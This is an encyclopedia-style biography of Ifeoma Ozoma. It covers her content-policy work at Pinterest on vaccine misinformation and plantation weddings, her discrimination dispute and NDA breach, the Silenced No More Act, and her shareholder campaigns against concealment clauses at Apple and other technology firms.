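# Ifeoma Ozoma: from technology company policy work to whistleblower advocacy

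## Who is Ifeoma Ozoma, and what did she do at Google, Facebook and Pinterest?

Ifeoma Ozoma is an American public policy specialist who worked at Google, Facebook and Pinterest and later became an advocate for people who speak out about their employers. She left Pinterest, the image-sharing site, in May 2020 and publicly accused it of race and sex discrimination the next month. The company replied that it had treated her fairly. She later co-sponsored the Silenced No More Act, a California law signed in 2021 that lets workers talk about harassment and discrimination even if they have agreed to confidentiality terms. Kapor Center's staff profile, *Ifeoma Ozoma*, gives her current post as Director of Technology Policy at Kapor Center Advocacy, where she works on legislation and on holding technology companies to account.

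Much of her later work concerns contracts that keep employees quiet. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to reveal specified information, and a non-disparagement clause forbids them to criticise the other party, even truthfully. Both can hinder whistleblowers, insiders who reveal an organisation's wrongdoing to authorities or the public.

### Education and jobs to 2020

Ozoma attended Choate Rosemary Hall, a private boarding school in Connecticut, and earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Yale in 2015. Google then hired her. She next spent about two years at Facebook before moving to Pinterest in July 2018, according to *Silicon Valley's Black Employees Question Corporate Claims That Black Lives Matter*, a June 2020 report by KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster. Those dates suggest she was at Google for roughly a year. She stayed at Pinterest for just under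 two years.

Ozoma worked in public policy at all three companies. Public policy staff represent a company to governments, regulators and campaign groups. They explain its products to legislators, follow bills that would affect it, and pass outsiders' complaints to colleagues who can act on them. At a company that hosts users' posts, many of those complaints are about content policy, the rules on what users may post and what the platform will show, recommend or advertise. Public policy staff typically advise on these rules, while other teams write and enforce them. This division affects how much of Pinterest's record can be attributed to Ozoma.

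Very little is public about what she did at Google and Facebook. A 2021 speaker biography in Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *TEC Talks* lists dealings with federal, state and foreign policymakers "at Pinterest, Facebook, and Google" without specifying which took place at each company. In a short questionnaire for TheBridge's *Ifeoma Ozoma*, a profile in a directory of people who work between technology and politics, she wrote that at Google she learned to lead projects across departments with very little guidance, a skill she "honed at Facebook". Neither profile names a project or bill she worked on at Google or Facebook.

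Ozoma's work at Pinterest is far better documented. She was Public Policy and Social Impact Manager. According to the International Journalism Festival's *Ifeoma Ozoma*, another speaker biography, her duties covered the company's policy partnerships worldwide, its dealings with US state governments, and the public policy side of keeping harmful content off the site. She also worked with a British suicide prevention helpline and on the international expansion of well-being exercises that experts had designed for Pinterest's users.

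In *Pay Us What You Owe* (2021), a podcast interview with There Are No Girls On The Internet, Ozoma recalled spending her first week at Pinterest pressing the general counsel, the trust and safety team and the content policy team to remove Alex Jones, the American conspiracy broadcaster, which they did. She had argued that Jones's material already broke several of the site's rules. She had also argued that a company that acts on posts because it knows they misinform people has a misinformation policy, whether or not it admits it, and should write that policy down and publish it. She conceded that few people would read it, but said a company making such decisions should be open about what they are and why it makes them.

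### Vaccine misinformation

Pinterest's community guidelines had barred users from promoting anti-vaccination advice since 2017, the year before Ozoma arrived, and the company had never accepted advertising for such advice, as it explained in an August 2019 announcement that she signed. But it lacked a way to enforce the ban in search. Ozoma said in a February 2019 NPR interview, carried by WUSF, that much of the content in search results for "vaccine" was anti-vaccine advice that broke the guidelines.

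She told the podcast that her health work began with a "landscape analysis", a survey of what was on the platform and whom it affected. She worried about Pinterest's audience because the company was telling investors and advertisers that eight in ten American mothers used the site, and people who had come to plan a nursery would not be wary of medical falsehoods. Almost every health misinformation site she looked at sold supplements, and she argued that Pinterest should take these sites as seriously as dangerous supplements, which it would treat as spam. Inside the company, she argued against treating one anti-abortion site's false claims about birth control and abortion services as opinion, because they were health misinformation and the site aimed them at Black communities.

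Pinterest took its first big measure in late 2018, when it stopped returning any results for searches related to vaccines. It had tried deleting anti-vaccination posts one by one but could not remove them all, so it blocked the searches through which most people would find them. Pinterest did not announce the change, and the public learned of it in February 2019 from The Wall Street Journal's *Pinterest Blocks Vaccination Searches in Move to Control the Conversation*. A spokesperson told Fortune (2019) that the company blocks a search, temporarily or permanently, when it "returns largely polluted results that violate our policies". Pinterest also blocked searches for cancer cures.

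Ozoma defended the block to The Wall Street Journal as better "than to lead people down what is like a recommendation rabbit hole", but it left gaps. Users could still save vaccine images to their own boards, and saving an anti-vaccine image could bring suggestions of more like it. The block also hid sound medical advice along with the bad. In remarks to The Guardian that HuffPost quoted, Ozoma acknowledged that there was bad content the company had not yet reached, and said she hoped to move "from breaking the site to surfacing only good content".

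In February 2019, Pinterest also began blocking anti-vaccination websites and put the website of Live Action, an anti-abortion group, on its list of blocked pornography sites. The Live Action block had become a public dispute by June, when Fortune (2019) covered it. Because the pornography label plainly did not fit, it was hard for outsiders to tell which rule Pinterest was applying. The Wall Street Journal had raised a broader concern in February that the vaccine block showed how much power technology companies have to censor discussion of contested subjects.

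The replacement for the empty page arrived in August 2019. From then on a search for "measles", "vaccine safety" or a related term returned results from four sources only:

- the World Health Organization (WHO);
- the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC);
- the American Academy of Pediatrics;
- the Vaccine Safety Net, a network of websites that the WHO set up to provide reliable vaccine information in various languages.

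Pinterest removed comments, recommendations and advertisements from the page because it considered it irresponsible to show misinformation next to expert material. It continued to delete health misinformation elsewhere on the site, along with the accounts that spread it. Posts from the four sources could now also appear in users' home feeds and among related images. The new search worked in English, on the web and in the phone apps. It relied on a list of search terms that staff had to keep extending as people found ways around it.

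The announcement also said that deletion alone would not be enough, because opponents of vaccination made striking images while medical bodies published text, leaving more misinformation than information to find on a visual platform. Pinterest's designers therefore began helping health organisations turn their advice into pictures, starting with the American Academy of Pediatrics.

On 28 August 2019, according to the list in the World Health Organization's *Statements*, its Director-General welcomed "Pinterest's leadership in protecting public health" and hoped other platforms would follow. The same list includes a statement from a week later on vaccine misinformation on Facebook and Instagram. Ozoma believes that Pinterest's example forced Facebook and others to explain themselves. The order of events is consistent with that, though a measles outbreak was also putting pressure on all of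 them at the time. Her biographies also mention praise from The Washington Post's editorial board and The New York Times, which cited work she had led when it gave Pinterest a 2019 Good Tech Award.

According to the festival biography, Ozoma led the August 2019 search project, and KQED reported her saying that she led Pinterest's work on vaccine misinformation. She was certainly the public voice of that work in newspapers and on the radio. But Pinterest, which had its own policy and enforcement teams, did the blocking and deletions and maintained the term list. By her own estimate, more than half of the articles about Pinterest in the month before its April 2019 stock market listing mentioned her work.

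Evidence that the policy worked is favourable but weak. In *How Pinterest beat back vaccine misinformation*, the health technology reporter Brodwin (2020) found that Pinterest seemed to be succeeding against misinformation where Facebook was failing, most clearly on vaccines. She gives no count of anti-vaccine posts before and after the policy, and she notes that many collections recommending unproven treatments for anxiety and weight loss remained. Neil Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University who studies online extremism, told Brodwin the results suggested that Facebook might make more progress if it moderated more. He also thought Pinterest was too small to change the overall picture, because people who cannot find what they want on one network move to another.

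A platform that relies on health agencies to decide what is true will also enforce their mistakes until they correct them, as Pinterest did during the pandemic. Early in 2020, the CDC advised that the general public did not need masks, and Pinterest banned mask advertisements and cracked down on users' posts about masks. It reversed itself after the CDC changed its advice. By September 2020, after Ozoma had left, Pinterest was treating COVID-19 searches the same way as vaccine searches.

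Ozoma's festival biography says she received a Healthy Corporate Citizen Award from the Public Health Association of British Columbia in 2019. The association created the award to draw attention to what corporations can do for public health (PHABC, 2024), and the 2016 award went to a food retailer, Nature’s Fare Markets (2017). The 2019 award may therefore have honoured Pinterest, with Ozoma as its representative. Her biography's claim that she won it personally lacks confirmation from the association's list of winners.

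### Plantation weddings

The second policy began with a letter from Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. Elite Daily reported that in October 2019 the group contacted Pinterest and four wedding businesses (The Knot, Zola, Brides and Martha Stewart Weddings) about former slave plantations that are now rented out for weddings. In the letter, quoted by W Magazine, the group accused the industry of denying the violence of slavery by "promoting plantations as romantic places to marry". The issue was particularly relevant to Pinterest because wedding planning is one of its main uses, and its software was suggesting plantations to users.

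Ozoma's job was to deal with outside groups on content safety, so the request came to her. She told the podcast that she agreed with it and passed Color of Change's material to the content safety team, along with her own recommendation that Pinterest stop promoting the venues. The head of content policy pushed back. Ozoma told KQED that she was marked down in a later performance review for not arguing that Pinterest should keep promoting plantations.

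Pinterest nonetheless did what she had recommended. A spokesperson told ABC News on 4 December 2019 that weddings should stand for "love and unity" and that plantations represent neither (Thorbecke, 2019, *Pinterest and The Knot take a stand against 'plantation weddings'*). The spokesperson also thanked Color of Change for raising the issue.

Pinterest set out to limit the spread of plantation wedding content but did not remove it, according to the Texas television station KVUE. It would keep such content out of its autocomplete suggestions, search recommendations and notification emails, and would stop helping outside search engines find it. It accepted no advertisements for these weddings. Anyone who searched for plantation weddings could still see the posts, now under a notice that some results might violate Pinterest's policies.

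Among other companies, Zola stopped listing plantation venues altogether, while The Knot and Brides said they would no longer allow content that glorified plantations' history, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Wedding sites reconsider promoting former plantations as venues*. Plantations were among The Knot's paying vendors, and its spokesperson told Fox Business, in *Pinterest, The Knot and other wedding platforms move away from plantation weddings*, that the problem was how venues "with a history of slavery describe their properties to couples". Pinterest still let users save plantation wedding content but stopped helping to spread it, much as its 2018 vaccine block had left people's saved images alone.

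It is easier to tell who deserves credit for this decision than in the vaccine case. Color of Change started the campaign and pressed five companies, Ozoma argued for its request inside Pinterest, and her colleagues in content policy had to agree to it. Ozoma counts more than 40 headlines that praised Pinterest for the decision. Those first reports appeared when the company had only begun to make the changes, too early to measure whether plantations turned up less often in users' suggestions.

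## Why did she leave Pinterest, and what followed when she spoke out?

When Pinterest stopped promoting plantation weddings in December 2019, Ozoma had been disputing her pay with the company for more than a year. She left five months later. She said that Pinterest had underpaid her from the start, did too little after a colleague leaked her personal details, and punished her for complaining. Pinterest maintained that it had treated her fairly.

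Many of the dates below come from Cohen Milstein's *Verified Shareholder Derivative Consolidated Complaint* (2021), filed on behalf of shareholders who later sued Pinterest's leaders. The shareholders' lawyers interviewed former employees and read internal company documents. The complaint is the fullest account, but it presents only the shareholders' side. The defendants denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

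### Job level and pay

Pinterest, like most technology companies, sorted its staff into numbered levels, each with its own pay range. Ozoma negotiated hard before she joined in July 2018, and the company told her its offer was the best it could do for the role but did not tell her the level. In September she first saw her team's chart and learned that she was at level 4, the second lowest, while her manager, a white man, was at level 8. The shareholders allege that she had more relevant experience than he did and that the two split the work equally.

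Her manager told her they would deal with her pay at the end of the year. No real promotion followed, and in May 2019 she hired a lawyer, who argued that Pinterest should have placed her at level 6. Pinterest answered that she had too few years of experience, a criterion that was not on the chart, according to Cohen Milstein. The Root's *'There Is Literally No Way to Catch Up'*, an August 2020 interview with Ozoma and her colleague Aerica Shimizu Banks, puts the gap at three levels rather than two.

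Ozoma estimated that she lost hundreds of thousands of dollars in stock options. Technology companies pay partly in stock, which they promise at hiring and deliver over several years, so a low starting level costs an employee more if the shares rise. Ozoma told The Root that the shortfall was the difference between "going on vacation and buying a house".

A former Pinterest insider disagreed, telling Business Insider anonymously that both women were already well paid and had received several raises, and that theirs was a story of "mismanaged expectations". Banks replied that she had received neither a raise nor a promotion. The underlying disagreement was over whether Ozoma's level should depend on her years of experience, as Pinterest argued, or on the work she was doing, as she argued. Outsiders cannot settle it without the chart and the pay records.

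### The leak of her personal details

In June 2019, a month after Ozoma hired her lawyer, a Pinterest employee leaked internal documents to Project Veritas, a conservative group known for undercover videos. The documents concerned the block on Live Action and other content decisions. In one, Ozoma had suggested looking into a warning label for posts by the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, whom she described as a white supremacist. Project Veritas then released a video that included her photograph and contact details. Users of extremist forums spread it, and she received death and rape threats. At least two other women at Pinterest had their details exposed.

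According to Cohen Milstein, Ozoma and Banks had warned Pinterest's lawyers before the video appeared that staff would become targets, and a senior lawyer had replied that there was no evidence of a leak. Once the threats began, Ozoma asked twice what protection the company could offer. Hours later, someone from the legal team asked her to contact Storyful, an outside firm she knew from her work on health misinformation. The legal team also asked Storyful to find out whether Shapiro was a white supremacist. Ozoma took this to mean that Pinterest was checking her remark when it should have been attending to her safety. The company took more than a week to make a serious attempt to get the details taken down, and in the meantime she turned to friends at Facebook and Google.

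Pinterest's chief executive, Ben Silbermann, wrote to Ozoma that day that he was concerned "we didn't take the right steps". The Root reported that he also apologised and offered to send a security officer to her home, which she declined. It also reported that Pinterest did not punish the leaker, but Ozoma told KQED that the company fired him a week later. Her account is more credible because it favours Pinterest.

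### The review and the exit

In November 2019 a news report revealed that Pinterest would not give holiday pay to its contract cleaners, guards and caterers, and the company set out to find the reporter's source. Cohen Milstein's witnesses said investigators took employees' phones, went through their social media accounts and repeatedly asked whether Ozoma was responsible. The inquiry began a week after she told Pinterest she was willing to go to court over her pay. The timing fits her claim of retaliation but does not prove it, because a company might well investigate such a leak anyway.

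In January 2020, Ozoma received a performance review from the same manager, whom she had by then complained about several times. He in effect accused her of bias because she had not presented the other side of the argument about plantation weddings. That same month, Pinterest's head of human resources publicly cited the plantation decision as a benefit of a more diverse workforce. A former colleague told the shareholders' lawyers that the manager had also faulted Ozoma for taking feedback badly. He dismissed this colleague's favourable assessment of Ozoma because the two women were friends, although he had approved the colleague as a reviewer.

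Ozoma had already filed a complaint with California's civil rights agency, then called the Department of Fair Employment and Housing (DFEH) and now the Civil Rights Department. Californians generally need a "right-to-sue" notice from the agency before they can sue for discrimination under state law. The agency can issue a notice without investigating, so a notice does not mean the agency found the claim to be true.

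Sources disagree about when she filed. Cohen Milstein gives July 2019, while The Root at one point puts the filing after her resignation. July 2019 is the better date because The Root also describes managers intimidating the two women after they had filed, which could only have happened while they still worked there.

Both women obtained the right to sue, but neither did. They told The Root that they had found their legal options insufficient. Their last day at Pinterest was 22 May 2020, and on 2 July they said on NBC's *Today* show that they had settled their DFEH claims confidentially. The settlement dates are not public, so it is unclear whether Ozoma signed hers before she left. Personnel Today reported that each woman received less than a year's pay in severance. Because the claims ended in private agreements, neither the DFEH nor any court decided whether Pinterest had underpaid Ozoma,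 neglected her safety or retaliated against her.

### Aerica Shimizu Banks

Banks came from Google in May 2019 to open Pinterest's Washington office and was the third member of the public policy team. Pinterest placed her at level 5, one above Ozoma and three below their manager. In September she complained to human resources that the manager had made racially charged comments about her background and criticised her "tone". The department found that he had made the comments but had meant no harm.

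Banks then led the internal case for restoring the contractors' holiday pay. Pinterest restored it, but she says its general counsel rebuked her and stripped her of responsibilities. She told KQED that the company kept challenging only her expenses for work with Black organisations and businesses. She filed her own DFEH complaint in January 2020 and received her right-to-sue notice the next month.

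### Speaking out despite an NDA

After the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, Pinterest declared that its Black employees mattered. Ozoma and Banks considered this hypocritical, and on 15 June each published a long Twitter thread about her time at the company. Ozoma wrote that she had just fought "for over a full year to be paid and leveled fairly". Banks described "glaringly unfair pay, intense discrimination, and terrifying retaliation", as quoted in The Hill's *2 black women allege racial discrimination at Pinterest after leaving company* (2020).

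Ozoma was breaking an NDA when she spoke out. According to Michigan Public's *'It Really Is A Gag Order'*, a March 2021 radio report, it was the kind most employees of large technology firms sign, and it barred her from discussing nearly everything that happened inside Pinterest, including discrimination. This suggests it was the agreement she signed as an employee. Her DFEH settlement was also confidential, so if she had already signed it by 15 June, her posts may have breached both agreements. Neither agreement appears to be public. California law already protected workers who spoke about sexual harassment and sex discrimination, but it did not clearly protect those who spoke about racial discrimination.

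She consulted a lawyer before posting. "If Pinterest decided to sue me, I would be bankrupted," she told the programme. Pinterest did not sue. Michigan Public also reported that she had kept quiet for more than a year, but she posted only 24 days after leaving. The longer period makes sense only if it is counted from an earlier stage of the dispute, such as when she hired her lawyer in May 2019.

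Pinterest first responded that it had investigated thoroughly and was "confident both employees were treated fairly". Silbermann told staff much the same in an email within hours. Banks objected that the investigators were not independent, since the public policy team belonged to the legal department, whose managers oversaw the inquiries into complaints about their own staff.

Business Insider reported that Color of Change, the group behind the plantation campaign, wanted Pinterest to apologise to the two women and compensate them. A week after the posts, Silbermann changed his tone, writing that "parts of our culture are broken" and that he was embarrassed not to have understood how much some employees had suffered. In August a spokesperson told The Root, "We never want anyone to feel the way Ifeoma and Aerica did". Silbermann and the spokesperson apologised for the company's culture and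 for how the women had felt, but did not admit that Pinterest had underpaid or punished them.

### The walkout and the Brougher settlement

Pinterest's board set up a special committee on 28 June 2020 to examine the former employees' concerns. The committee interviewed 350 current and former staff, according to Cohen Milstein's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Actions* (2022). In December it published recommendations on Pinterest's culture, and the board adopted them unanimously.

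On 11 August 2020, before the committee had finished, Françoise Brougher sued Pinterest for sex discrimination and retaliation. She had been the company's chief operating officer, second only to Silbermann, until he fired her in April. Fortune (2020) reported that the public statements by Ozoma and Banks had encouraged her to come forward.

Three days later, employees who were already working from home staged a virtual walkout by signing off the company's computer system. More than 350 of Pinterest's 2,400 employees, about 15 per cent, had signed up for the protest, according to *Pinterest workers stage protest after discrimination allegations* (Frier, 2020). An employee petition with 445 signatures called for openness about pay and promotion. It also called for women to hold 25 per cent of the posts in the two layers below the chief executive, and underrepresented minorities 8 per cent.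 On the day of the walkout, Pinterest postponed announcing a new board member. Axios' *Pinterest employees stage walkout, new board member delayed* (2020) linked the protest to long-running anger inside the company.

Brougher settled in December 2020 for $22.5 million. Law Street Media's *Pinterest Settles Former COO’s Gender Discrimination Suit for $22.5M* reports that $20 million went to her and her lawyers and $2.5 million to helping women and underrepresented groups in the technology industry. A spokesperson confirmed to The Hill that Pinterest did not have to admit liability (*Pinterest settling former executive’s gender discrimination lawsuit for $22.5M*).

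Ozoma called the settlement a "slap in the face". She and Banks, both Black women, had taken the risk of speaking out first and left with less than a year's pay each, while a white executive who spoke out after them received millions. Others in the industry, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, also saw a racial disparity.

The cases did differ legally. Brougher filed a public lawsuit and said she was ready to go to trial, which threatened Pinterest with months of hearings and disclosures. Ozoma and Banks settled confidential agency complaints and never sued. Pinterest had fired Brougher, while the other two resigned. Workers who resign must usually show that conditions were intolerable before a court will treat them as dismissed. Brougher had also refused to sign the NDA Pinterest offered her.

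Brougher's potential losses were also much larger. She said she had made 37 cents for every dollar her male counterparts earned (Wahba, 2020, *Ousted Pinterest exec says more transparency needed to fight Silicon Valley pay*). That ratio matches the first-year stock awards in the shareholders' complaint, which were 300,000 shares for her and 812,500 for the chief financial officer. At Pinterest's listing price, hers were worth $5.7 million and his $15.4 million.

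These differences explain why Brougher could demand more, but they only partly answer the critics. Ozoma had told The Root that most people in her position could not afford a lawyer. And when compensation is based on lost earnings, employees whom a company has placed at the lowest levels will receive the least. The comparison is also inexact because the terms of Ozoma's and Banks's settlements remain confidential.

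### The shareholders' lawsuit

On 30 November 2020 Rhode Island's public pension fund sued Pinterest's directors and senior executives, and other shareholders brought similar cases. These were derivative suits, in which shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf and any recovery goes to the company. The shareholders argued that the leaders had harmed Pinterest by practising or tolerating discrimination. Pinterest asked the court to dismiss the case because the shareholders had not first asked the board to act. The two sides entered mediation before the judge ruled.

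They reached a deal in November 2021. The defendants denied all wrongdoing, and both sides agreed that the deal was no admission of fault, according to Cohen Milstein's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2021). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* reports that Pinterest told the press it had "reached a resolution with certain shareholders who raised concerns".

Pinterest committed to spend $50 million on workplace reforms within ten years. That is an average of $5 million a year, less than half a per cent of the $1.1 billion in annual revenue the company had reached under Brougher. None of the money was compensation for the shareholders, Ozoma or Banks.

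Several of the reforms, most of which were to last at least five years, correspond closely to Ozoma's complaints. Pinterest agreed to:

- show employees the job levels of staff across the company, and the pay ranges for all levels in their own line of work;
- hire outside auditors to compare pay, ratings and promotions by sex and race;
- forbid employees to publish colleagues' personal details, and offer help to anyone who became a target;
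- teach its workplace investigators to step aside when they had a conflict of interest.

At a hearing in January 2022, Judge William Alsup said he had seen "cosmetic settlement after cosmetic settlement" and that the Pinterest settlement looked similar, as reported in Law360's *The Employees' Retirement System of Rhode Island, derivatively on behalf of PINTEREST*. He still gave it final approval on 9 June 2022, according to Cohen Milstein's *In re Pinterest Derivative Litigation*.

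Pinterest also promised not to enforce NDAs against people who had made claims of sex or race discrimination, as long as they kept to the facts of what had happened and how they had reported it. The promise did not cover claims about age, disability or religion and, as worded, did not protect anyone who revealed the terms of a settlement.

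## What did she do through Earthseed to protect workers who speak out?

After leaving Pinterest in 2020, Ozoma founded the consultancy Earthseed. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments* page lists its services as advice to individuals, organisations and companies on technology accountability, public policy, health misinformation and related communications. Interviewed by Hendrix (2021) in *How to Build a Slingshot to Take on Big Tech Goliaths*, she called Earthseed the "umbrella" for all her work since Pinterest: a California bill, a handbook for technology workers, and pressure on companies through their shareholders.

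The name comes from Octavia Butler's novel *Parable of the Sower*, where Earthseed is a religion whose central belief is that God is change. In another interview, Ozoma and De Angelis's *Breaking the Code of Silence* (2026), she said the books taught her that she could not change everything but could change small things within her reach. Given her background in political science and public policy, that meant changing laws.

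Earthseed does not appear to have made its clients or income public. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on technology and society, paid for at least part of the handbook, according to The Verge Today (2021).

### The Silenced No More Act

Two California laws from 2018, both responses to the #MeToo movement, already limited what employers could keep quiet. Under the STAND Act (SB 820), a settlement could no longer stop a worker from disclosing the facts of a sexual harassment or sex discrimination claim she had filed in court or with a state agency. For people still in their jobs, SB 1300 barred employers from making a job, raise or bonus depend on a promise of silence about unlawful acts.

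The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), an analysis of the new bill, identified a gap in each law. The STAND Act did not cover discrimination based on race, religion, age, disability or any ground other than sex. SB 1300 did not cover separation agreements, which people sign when they leave a job, usually in exchange for severance pay.

Senator Connie Leyva, who had also written the STAND Act, introduced SB 331 on 8 February 2021 to close both gaps. Earthseed was one of the bill's three sponsors, along with the California Employment Lawyers Association and Equal Rights Advocates. In California, a sponsor is an outside person or group that proposes or backs a bill, while in Congress a sponsor is a legislator. Some accounts confuse sponsoring the bill with introducing it. Constantine Cannon's *2021 Whistleblower of the Year Candidate*,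 a law firm's tribute to Ozoma, says she teamed up with Leyva "to introduce" the bill, which only a legislator can do.

Ozoma told Hendrix that she had asked several prominent technology accountability groups to support the bill and that most were not interested. The bill still passed, by 58 votes to 13 in the Assembly and 30 to 8 in the final Senate vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB331* (2021). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 7 October 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2022.

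| Type of agreement | Before the Act | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement of a claim filed in court or with a state agency | Could not hide the facts of sex-based claims | Cannot hide the facts of harassment or discrimination claims on any protected ground |
| Terms an employer requires for a job, raise or bonus | Could not forbid disclosure of unlawful acts | Same rule, and any limit on discussing working conditions must include a set sentence |
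| Separation agreement | No equivalent rule | Cannot forbid disclosure of unlawful acts; must include the sentence if it limits discussion of working conditions; worker gets at least five business days to consult a lawyer |

The protected grounds now include race, ancestry, religion, age (40 and over), disability, sexual orientation, gender identity, medical condition, marital status and military service. The settlement rule also applies to claims against landlords.

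Suppose a Black woman files a complaint with the state agency alleging that her employer pays her less than men and less than white colleagues, and then settles. A settlement signed in 2021 could forbid her to discuss the race discrimination but not the sex discrimination. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, describes the same problem. The distinction was hard to follow in practice because a single fact, such as a white man's salary, could be evidence for both claims. Under a settlement signed on or after 1 January 2022, she may discuss both.

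The wider settlement rule does not apply to earlier agreements, so it did not cover Ozoma's own settlement with Pinterest. On Twitter she celebrated the Act as freeing "40 MILLION people" from silence, but that is roughly California's whole population, including children and retired people.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 331* (2021) requires contracts to include, at least in substance, a sentence that begins "Nothing in this agreement prevents you from discussing or disclosing" and covers harassment, discrimination and any other conduct the worker has reason to believe is unlawful. The worker therefore does not have to prove that the conduct broke the law, and the conduct does not have to involve discrimination. The Senate committee gave the example of a restaurant, which could still forbid its staff to say that the hamburgers taste bad but could not forbid them to reveal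 that the meat is spoiled.

Some things may stay secret:

- the amount of a settlement or severance payment;
- trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts;
- the identity of the person who made the claim, if that person asks for this and no government agency or official is a party.

An employer may still require departing workers to give up their right to sue, so someone who accepts can describe the discrimination in public but cannot take it to court.

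A worker who complains of discrimination only to human resources and then settles can still sign away the right to speak. The rules for separation agreements do not apply to a negotiated settlement of a discrimination claim that the worker has already filed, and a complaint through the employer's own procedure counts as filing. But the rule for settlements covers only claims filed in court or with an agency. The agreement must be voluntary and informed, give her something of value, and allow her the chance to consult a lawyer.

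Thirteen business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the bill would hurt workers. Employers do not have to pay severance, but they offer it to avoid lawsuits and to protect their confidential information and reputation. The groups warned that the bill would "essentially eliminate" severance by removing those benefits. They also predicted costly litigation and said trial lawyers would gain the most.

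Leyva addressed part of this objection with amendments. The final text expressly allows employers to obtain a release from legal claims, protect trade secrets and keep the size of the payment confidential. The remaining concern was reputation. The committee conceded that severance agreements might become somewhat less valuable to employers for protecting it, but argued that the loss was small because few former employees could afford to pay damages and a company that sues one for speaking out looks bad.

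That reply is not entirely convincing. According to the same analysis, even an unenforceable clause can frighten people into silence, and that silence is much of what an employer pays for. Some employers may well have offered less severance as a result. A better answer is that secrecy also harms people who never signed anything. As the committee pointed out, NDAs can keep victims from discovering that their experience is part of a pattern, and those other victims receive none of the severance.

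Washington passed a law of the same name in March 2022, and it took effect on 9 June. It is stricter on employers. It covers wage violations and applies to settlements whether or not the worker has filed a claim. It also cancels silence terms that employees accepted when hired or during employment, even before the law existed, but not those in earlier settlements. An employer that breaks the law owes the worker at least $10,000 in damages.

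### Taking the protections beyond California

State laws left out most technology workers. While the California bill was in the legislature, Ozoma began asking companies to extend the bill's protection to all their employees. She co-founded the Transparency in Employment Agreements Coalition, whose partners included Meredith Benton of the investment consultancy Whistle Stop Capital. Ozoma argued that companies would have to change their contracts in California anyway, so they had little reason to keep worse terms elsewhere.

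According to *Microsoft is the latest company to drop NDAs* (Hinchliffe, 2022), the coalition approached about seven large technology companies. Two smaller software companies, Expensify and Twilio, agreed to extend the protections. Apple declined and said its existing policy was enough.

The coalition then turned to shareholder proposals, which are requests that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Companies usually do not have to act on them, even when they pass. Ozoma believed these proposals tended to fail because nobody had clearly made the case to shareholders, so her team focused on the largest fund managers, including Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street.

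### Apple

Nia Impact Capital, an investment firm in Oakland, California, filed the Apple proposal in September 2021. It asked the board to report publicly on the risks of "concealment clauses". Nia used this term for NDAs, non-disparagement clauses and arbitration agreements (which send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court) that limit workers' ability to discuss unlawful acts. The coalition's announcement, Open MIC's *Shareholders Tell Apple*, said investors were asking Apple to add protective language to its contracts, but the resolution requested only the report.

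Nia Impact Capital argued to investors that clauses that hide discrimination are a financial risk, because they can let it build up until many workers come forward at once, at great cost to the company. Its *Apple Exempt Solicitation*, a filing that urged shareholders to vote yes, used Pinterest's walkout and settlements as its example of what can follow when workers break their NDAs.

In October 2021, Apple asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, for permission to leave the proposal off the ballot. Apple argued that "the company's policy is to not use such clauses".

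Cher Scarlett, a former software engineer on Apple's security team, had evidence to the contrary. Apple had offered her severance if she withdrew a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal labour agency, and agreed not to "encourage" other complaints, according to The Irish Times' *Apple to end employee gagging clauses after activist campaign* (2022). She filed a whistleblower complaint with the SEC in October, later gave documents to Nia, and broke her NDA in November by showing the terms to the press. Her evidence was strong because the terms were Apple's own, but it concerned only one agreement and could not show how common such terms were.

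The SEC refused Apple's request in December because the company had not "substantially implemented the proposal", Love and Nellis reported in *US SEC allows Apple shareholder's push for details on non-disclosure*. It also rejected Apple's argument that the proposal tried to "micromanage" the company, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers*. The decision allowed the vote to go ahead but did not settle whether Apple had misled the SEC. In January 2022, treasurers from eight US states asked the SEC to investigate this.

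Shareholders narrowly passed the proposal on 4 March 2022. Apple's *Current Report* (2022) lists 4,784,964,717 votes in favour and 4,777,582,306 against, a majority of 50.04 per cent. With abstentions included, support was 49.3 per cent. Apple later overstated the result when it wrote that holders of "a majority of Apple shares" had requested the report.

Apple published the report, *Our Commitment to an Open and Collaborative Workplace*, in December 2022. It said that outside lawyers had reviewed the company's policies and agreements in places where about 96 per cent of its staff worked. The lawyers found "limited instances" of terms that a person could reasonably read as a ban on discussing harassment, discrimination or other unlawful conduct. These terms appeared in contracts with both employees and independent contractors. Apple promised not to enforce them and to improve its wording,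 and it rated the risk to the company as low.

These findings suggest that Apple's 2021 statement to the SEC was at best incomplete, since some of its contracts contradicted its policy. Apple did not say how many contracts did so or quote any of them. It promised only to stop enforcing concealment clauses and to make "improvements and clarifications", although Nia's chief executive, Kristin Hull, said it had agreed to "remove" them from its contracts worldwide. A worker who reads an old clause and has never heard of the promise may still keep quiet.

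Apple also disclosed that since January 2022 it had included the California sentence in its separation agreements throughout the United States. It made that change while the proposal was pending, two months before the vote.

### Salesforce, Microsoft and Google

At Salesforce, a business software company, the campaign succeeded without a vote. Whistle Stop Capital withdrew its proposal in April 2022 when the company promised to extend the benefits of the California law to all its US employees. Salesforce (2022) said it would make the changes by the end of that year.

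Microsoft announced its new terms on 8 June 2022, the day before Washington's law took effect. Its US settlement and separation agreements no longer forbid workers to disclose alleged discrimination, harassment, retaliation, sexual assault or wage violations, according to the trade publication Employee Benefits. The company's announcement, Pannoni and Coleman's *Microsoft announces four new employee workforce initiatives*, describes a change to "confidentiality agreements in dispute resolution". Hinchliffe overstated the change when she wrote that Microsoft would drop non-disclosure clauses from separation agreements altogether. The new law would have required much of this for staff in Washington, where Microsoft has its headquarters, but the company voluntarily included employees in other states.

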